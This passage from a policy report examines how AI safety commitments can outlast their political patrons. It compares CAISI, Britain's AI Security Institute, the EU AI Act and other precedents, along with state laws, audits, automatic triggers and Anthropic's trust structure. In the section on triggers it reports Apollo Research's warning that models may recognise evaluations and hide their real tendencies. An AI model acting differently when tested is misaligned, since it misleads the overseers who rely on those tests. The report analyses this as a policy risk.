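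The centre's funding never matched those duties. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the centre, counted about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan. It estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. But the White House had requested $27 million for 2027, which suggests that it was not trying to deprive the centre of money.

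Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline in June, but that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. According to Reuters, a White House official later told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer to the president's staff. In the spring, Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre.

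Opinions differ on whether this will help. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes critics who fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the industry, and quotes others who think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Supporters of working through confidants would expect the extra attention and money, and they may be right in the short run, since test results that reach the president's staff are more likely to influence a decision. But the centre would then depend on Kratsios and Cairncross keeping their jobs and staying interested.

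Transformer argues that a statute would protect the centre from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. A statute would make outright abolition much harder, but one that only established the centre would probably not have prevented anything on the list above. To prevent those things, Congress would have had to write specific duties into the law, such as a duty to publish.

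### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also has no statute of its own, and it began with closer ties to one leader than the American centre did. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up a taskforce on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who reported directly to him. That November, Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. His government let its older AI Council lapse the same year, so a body of this kind could disappear with little fuss.

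Sunak lost the general election of July 2024. The new Labour government kept the institute and in February 2025 gave it its present name, to stress crime and national security. Ministers had talked of giving it a legal basis, but the table shows its progress without one. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, and ABC News at about eight times. The two estimates use different figures for CAISI's funding, but both imply that the institute receives $80–90 million a year.

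| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision |
| Yearly funding | $10–15 million | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of Britain's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Power to order changes to a model | None | None |
| Flaws credited to it in company reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
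| Leadership in 2026 | Two directors gone by July, then an acting head | An interim director from the intelligence service GCHQ |

The two bodies have the same weak legal basis, so the law cannot explain the difference between them. Funding explains part of it, because more money pays for a larger staff, which can find more flaws. The British institute has also made itself useful to other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and those agencies would lose something if it closed. This fits the case for organised support, though the supporters are more often officials and companies than voters.

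But Labour was not a hostile successor. It had promised tighter rules for the most powerful models than Sunak wanted, and it had little reason to close a respected institute that was already testing them. CAISI survived a more hostile successor in Trump, who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy. The British institute also still has some personal ties to the leader, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. This probably helps it now but could hurt it under a prime minister who wanted someone else.

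### The EU AI Act

The European Union chose a statute, and a well-connected company tried to weaken it before it passed. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add binding rules for general-purpose models, the large systems developers use to build many different products.

Mistral, a French AI company founded in April 2023, opposed those rules. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then his digital minister. In June 2023, O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 business leaders warned that the act could harm European competitiveness. That September, the French government appointed O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee advising it on AI.

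In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. O's connections probably don't fully explain the proposal. Germany had its own AI company to protect, and Macron had wanted a French technology champion long before Mistral existed. But O and Mensch were well placed to tell the French government what the rules would cost.

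The three countries nearly had the votes to block the law. A minority of EU governments can block most legislation if it includes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47%, so they needed only one more country of any size. In December negotiators agreed on binding rules, with lighter duties for most models and for many open-source ones. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Macron criticised the deal within days, but in February 2024 all 27 governments approved it.

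Mistral's side therefore won exemptions and lower requirements, but not the purely voluntary system it wanted. That is a good result for people who want commitments in law. Winning over one president was not enough, because the Parliament and most of the other governments also had to agree.

The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them for another year. The act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, have faced more opposition and delay. In July 2025, Mensch and dozens of other business leaders asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing many of those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the EU has since delayed parts of the act.

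The reasons for the delay included business pressure and the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed to comply. Supporters of flexible policy expect this kind of problem from a long and detailed law. The EU dealt with it through a known procedure in which the Commission published its reasons and the Parliament and national governments had to approve the change. Businesses had to spend months arguing publicly for more time.

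## Designs that reduce dependence on one person

A statute can lose its budget, its enforcers or the president's cooperation, so an AI safety commitment usually needs several protections. Extra protections help much less if the same person can remove them all. Simple arithmetic with invented probabilities illustrates roughly how much less.

### Shared risks and separate ones

Suppose that model testing under an executive order needs three things each year. The president must keep the order in force (a chance of 0.8), developers must keep volunteering their models (0.7), and the testing agency must have enough money and staff (0.9). If these risks are independent, the chance that testing survives the year is

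**0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504**

The testing ends if any one of the three conditions fails, so its chance of surviving three years is 0.504³, or about 0.13, even though none of the conditions looks hopeless alone. A rule that made testing compulsory would remove the need for volunteers and raise the three-year chance to about 0.37, even if nothing else improved.

If a policy needs only one support, and that support has a 0.8 chance of surviving each year, the policy has a 0.8³, or 0.512, chance of lasting three years. If a federal law and a state law both require the same safety report, the requirement ends only when both laws are gone. If each law has the same 0.512 chance of lasting three years and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − 0.512)², or about 0.76.

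That gain shrinks if one leader can remove both laws, for example by persuading Congress to repeal the federal law and override the state one. Each law in the table still has a 20% chance of failing in any year, but the share of that risk due to the leader varies.

| Supports | Yearly chance that the leader removes everything | Chance of lasting three years |
|---|---|---|
| One law | Makes no difference to the total | 0.51 |
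| Two laws | 0% | 0.76 |
| Two laws | 10% | 0.66 |
| Two laws | 20% | 0.51 |

In the last row, the second law adds no protection. Anyone who proposes a new protection should therefore find out who could remove it and whether that person could also remove the existing ones.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, owed a good deal to two leaders. Ronald Reagan's cabinet disagreed about how far to limit CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Reagan sided with his secretary of state, George Shultz, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Lee Thomas, who wanted deep cuts. Britain had a large chemical industry and resisted strict limits during the negotiations, but in 1988 Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, began to campaign for them.

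Reagan left office in January 1989, the month the treaty took effect, and Thatcher followed in November 1990. By then the treaty had its own ways of keeping countries in:

- From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out or left would lose most of its foreign customers.
- In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries. China and India, which had stayed out, then joined.
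- Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote. The change binds every member, with no new round of ratification.

The original Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries moved their deadline to 1996. Reagan and Thatcher had both left office by then.

The treaty also survived political opposition. In 1995 two House Republicans, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out, but neither passed. The treaty faced a harder test over HFCs, chemicals that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Adding new chemicals to the treaty requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Members agreed on one in 2016, and Donald Trump did not send it to the Senate in his first term. But American manufacturers had invested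 in replacements for HFCs and lobbied for a law to phase them down. Trump signed that law in December 2020, as part of a large spending bill, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022.

The treaty may have succeeded as much because of manufacturers' interests as because of its design. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. An AI developer that holds back a dangerous model has no substitute to sell in the meantime. Violations are also easier to catch with CFCs than with AI, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air but can't detect an untested model that way. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, which researchers later traced largely to eastern China.

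The fund and the trade measures are still worth copying. An AI agreement could give members early access to models to repair their banks and power grids, and deny it to countries that left. A president could still withdraw alone, but companies at home would have a reason to object because they would lose that access.

### The Warnock inquiry and Britain's embryology regulator

Britain's rules on embryo research began with a public inquiry. When Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, no law dealt clearly with human embryos in laboratories. In 1982 Thatcher's government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the subject.

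The Warnock committee reported in 1984. It recommended a statutory licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that age the embryo develops the first sign of a body axis. Warnock also wanted a limit in days because anyone, including a court, can count them. Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

Parliament took six more years to act, and for a while it seemed likely to reject the plan. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which gave MPs several years of evidence on how licensing worked. In April 1990 the House of Commons approved research up to 14 days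 by 364 votes to 193.

The 1990 act divides decisions between Parliament and a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority:

1. Parliament sets the main limits, including the 14-day rule, and makes it a crime to create embryos outside the body without a licence.
2. The authority licenses clinics and laboratories, inspects them and writes the detailed code of practice.
3. Ministers can permit some new techniques by regulation, but only if both houses of Parliament approve.

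The chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those fields must be a minority of the members. Clinics' licence fees supply most of the budget.

The authority has worked under every prime minister since John Major, although two governments tried to get rid of it. Labour planned to merge it with another regulator but dropped the plan in 2007 after a parliamentary committee objected. The coalition government elected in 2010 planned to abolish it and give its work to other bodies, but gave up in January 2013 after most respondents to a public consultation opposed the idea. The statute alone would not have stopped a government with a majority, but the authority also had defenders among clinics and researchers, who valued a licence that reassured the public.

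It also helped that British parties normally let their MPs vote by conscience on embryo research. A prime minister therefore cannot simply order a majority to change the rules, but there is no such custom for votes on AI.

The rules have changed with new evidence. From 2011 the authority asked expert panels to review mitochondrial donation, a technique that prevents some inherited diseases by using part of a second woman's egg. Parliament permitted it in 2015. The 14-day limit has been harder to change. In 1990 it restricted almost no research because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long, which probably helped it pass. By 2016 scientists had kept embryos alive for 13 days, and in 2024 the authority proposed a limit of 28 days, which only Parliament can introduce.

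An AI law could use the same opportunity by setting duties for abilities that no model yet has, while few companies would lose by it. The slow timetable is a worse example to follow, because AI can change greatly within six years. ChatGPT, for instance, did not exist in December 2020.

### Secure funding and career staff

The authority's licence fees are an example of secure funding, which reaches a public body without a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, had one of the strongest American versions. It draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024.

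This secure funding kept the bureau running for more than a decade while many Republicans in Congress wanted to close it, but it did not protect the bureau from a hostile director. In February 2025, Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment, and told the staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress reduced the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

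A law for CAISI could reduce that danger by funding the centre automatically and requiring it to spend the money on specified tests. It could also let state governments sue if the tests stopped. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the director of a body with power over companies from dismissal, so these duties would have to apply to whoever held the post.

Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies it oversees. Britain's embryology authority licenses more than a hundred clinics, so it can offend one without risking much of its income. CAISI would depend on a handful of developers, and if testing remained voluntary, any of them might threaten to stop paying. A fixed levy on every large developer would be safer than fees for individual tests.

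Career staff, who stay when an administration changes, can preserve a policy's details after its political backers leave. But their job protections have weakened. In 2025 the federal personnel office proposed making it easier to dismiss people in about 50,000 career posts that influence policy. AI companies can also hire away experts with salaries no agency could match. Career staff therefore protect a policy best when they write down what they know and train replacements.

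### Overlapping state laws

Kupor told Curi that the government may divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. That could give each rule to officials who know the subject, but it would add little protection against a hostile president, who controls all of those agencies but not state legislatures or state attorneys general.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027. Both require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which thezvi describes as a variation on the other two laws with outside audits added.

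If one of these laws were repealed, the others could partly replace it. A developer is unlikely to write a different safety plan for each state, so if California repealed its law, the developer would probably keep publishing the same plan for New York. Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, leaves office in January 2027, but the law stays in force unless the legislature changes it.

Each bill was still subject to one governor's veto. In December 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* warned that Governor Kathy Hochul might veto the RAISE Act, because the state senate had rejected changes she wanted. She signed it later that month, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

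Federal preemption is the largest risk the state laws share, because one act of Congress could override all of them. In the report's arithmetic, they therefore count as a single safeguard against a hostile Congress, though they count separately against a hostile president. Trump's order of December 2025 could not override them, but it did direct federal agencies to act. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting rule for developers, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain how its rules on deception might apply to state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. White House advisers were to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. The state laws survived in 2025 because House leaders dropped preemption from that year's defence bill.

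The overlap also takes up companies' time. The RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. States could agree on one form and one deadline without giving up their power to enforce them.

Even without preemption, the state laws would share a weakness because they rely heavily on plans that developers write for themselves. If developers all wrote vague plans, all of the laws would become less useful at once. The Great American AI Act draft has an audit standard that assesses the plan itself, which the Illinois audits do not. A standard like that would help more than a fourth state law with the same requirements.

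### Audits backed by securities law and contracts

Kupor expects securities law to give voluntary audits some force, because misled investors can sue. The software company SolarWinds is a close precedent. After Russian hackers broke into its products, the company paid $26 million in 2022 to settle a shareholder lawsuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in 2023. A judge dismissed most of the SEC's case in 2024 but allowed a claim that the company's website had misdescribed its security practices. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, after a change of administration. Private lawsuits were therefore the more durable protection, since shareholders did not need a regulator's permission to bring them.

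Reports to company boards can also have legal force, because shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors on those grounds. A Delaware judge let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A director who had received an auditor's warning about an AI model would find it hard to claim ignorance. However, insurers paid the Boeing settlement, so the directors lost little money.

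A contract can protect people whom securities law doesn't. A bank that buys an AI model could demand an independent audit and the right to cancel if the developer fails it. If the customer is the federal government, the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of any money recovered. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a False Claims Act case in which a former employee accused it of misrepresenting its cybersecurity to the government. A president has some influence over these cases because the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss them, but a private person can still start one.

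Companies that fear liability for false statements may publish less, or use phrases like "industry-leading safety" that courts often consider too vague to mislead anyone. State transparency laws reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish a plan. They therefore work better in combination with securities law, which makes false statements expensive.

### Published methods and shared records

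Roosevelt's officials could not defend an aide-mémoire they had never seen. Publishing a policy's terms and methods is an easy way to avoid this problem, and it works even after the body that wrote them has closed.

In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, free for anyone to use or change. Companies and other governments could still run it if a prime minister closed the institute. In late 2024 the British and American institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports. Because both governments and the public had the findings, an official in one government could not suppress them.

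Publication cannot be undone, so a testing agency needs to be careful about what it publishes. A published set of questions about making a virus, for example, would help criminals. The agency could keep such questions out of its reports and deposit them with two or three allied governments.

Old records also lose value quickly in AI. Officials may learn little about the models of 2026 from a test that challenged the best models of 2024. Published methods make it easier to restart a programme after a hostile leader has gone, but they don't ensure that new models are tested in the meantime.

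### Duties that follow from test results

A confidant can do the most harm to a safety rule when an official decides case by case whether to apply it. An automatic trigger removes much of that discretion because the law specifies which test result triggers which duty.

American law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital, the owners' cushion against losses, falls too low. Congress adopted the rule after a scandal about access. In 1987 five senators who had received political contributions linked to the financier Charles Keating met regulators who were examining his savings bank. The bank failed two years later and cost taxpayers about $3 billion. Regulators had let many other insolvent savings banks stay open, which increased the eventual losses. In 1991 Congress set the levels of capital at which regulators must act. If a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, they generally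 have 90 days to take it over.

An AI trigger could work as follows:

1. An agency publishes a threshold, such as the share of hidden hacking tasks that a model can complete.
2. An independent laboratory tests each new frontier model.
3. A score above the threshold automatically requires stronger safeguards and a 30-day delay.
4. An official can waive the delay only by publishing the reasons, and the waiver expires after a month.

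The timing of the test matters because a company can use a model internally before releasing it. Transformer quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten saying that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the American government knew of it. A trigger that applied only to public release would not have covered that month. The test also needs consequences. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed compulsory government evaluations of the most capable models, but its proposal would not let the government block a release.

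Automatic duties can also delay harmless models. Suppose developers produce 20 models in a year, two of them dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so half the delays would be unnecessary. That error rate may be acceptable for a 30-day delay but not for a permanent ban. This is a reason to attach light duties to an automatic result and leave heavy ones to a further review.

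Triggers fail when they measure the wrong thing. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because the rules let it largely ignore losses on its bonds. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, warns that models will soon recognise evaluations too well for tests of behaviour to reveal their real tendencies. A trigger based on those tests could then give false reassurance every time.

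Companies have written triggers too. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. In May 2025 the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. The trigger had influenced one release, but the company could change the policy without any outside body's approval.

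### Anthropic's trust and its founders

A company's safety promises can depend on its founders as much as a government's depend on its leader. Anthropic has an unusually elaborate structure to reduce this dependence. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects.

Two special shares largely determine who sits on Anthropic's board, according to the share prospectus it filed on 26 October (*Form S-1*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The newsletter writer Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders have enough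 votes to elect the other three.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. In October 2026, one of the five seats was vacant. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, was another trustee.

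The founders' power does not depend on any one of them. Any four of the seven can decide how their share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders cannot agree, its votes follow the split among ordinary voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. If each founder independently had a 90% chance of staying each year (another invented figure), the founders' control would have about a 46% chance of lasting ten years.

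The structure also limits investors' power. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Both companies supply Anthropic with computing power, so they have some influence through contracts.

It is less clear how far the trust can restrain the founders. An older criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms the company had not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees can still overrule the trust if they act together. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026),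 in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so they have to work mainly through the directors they choose.

Even a board majority that exists on paper can lapse while a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but until then its directors could not have outvoted the others.

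OpenAI's experience shows the risk of relying on a board's legal powers. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board had to reverse its decision. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). If Anthropic's board tried to remove Amodei, the company's employees could make the same threat. They could also join the founders in overruling the trust.

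Anthropic's finances also make it harder for its board to hold back a profitable model. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the public in November and another $26 billion privately. By Zinner's count, it also has roughly $900 billion in long-term spending commitments, mostly for computing, which it would still have to pay if the board held a model back.

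Anthropic's structure protects its mission fairly well against the loss of one founder or pressure from an outside shareholder, but much less well if most of the founders change their minds and the staff agree. The company could strengthen this protection by signing contracts that require it to tell large customers whenever anyone overrules the trust. It could also let an outside body enforce some of its safety promises, so that founders and employees could not undo those promises alone.

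### Matching the design to the loss

The designs protect against different events, so the best combination depends on how a policy is most likely to lose its patron.

| How the patron's support ends | Designs that help most | What could still defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| The patron dies or leaves suddenly | Published methods, shared records and career staff | A successor who understands the policy but does not want it |
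| A hostile successor takes office | State laws with their own enforcers; lawsuits by private people | Federal preemption; courts that dismiss the lawsuits |
| The confidant quarrels with the leader | Secure funding, with duties written into law | A new director who refuses to spend the money |
| The leader listens to a rival or changes their mind | Automatic triggers, with published reasons for any waiver | A test that misses the danger |
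| A company's founders leave or abandon a promise | A trust that elects most of the board; audits backed by contracts and securities law | Employees and investors who side with the founders |
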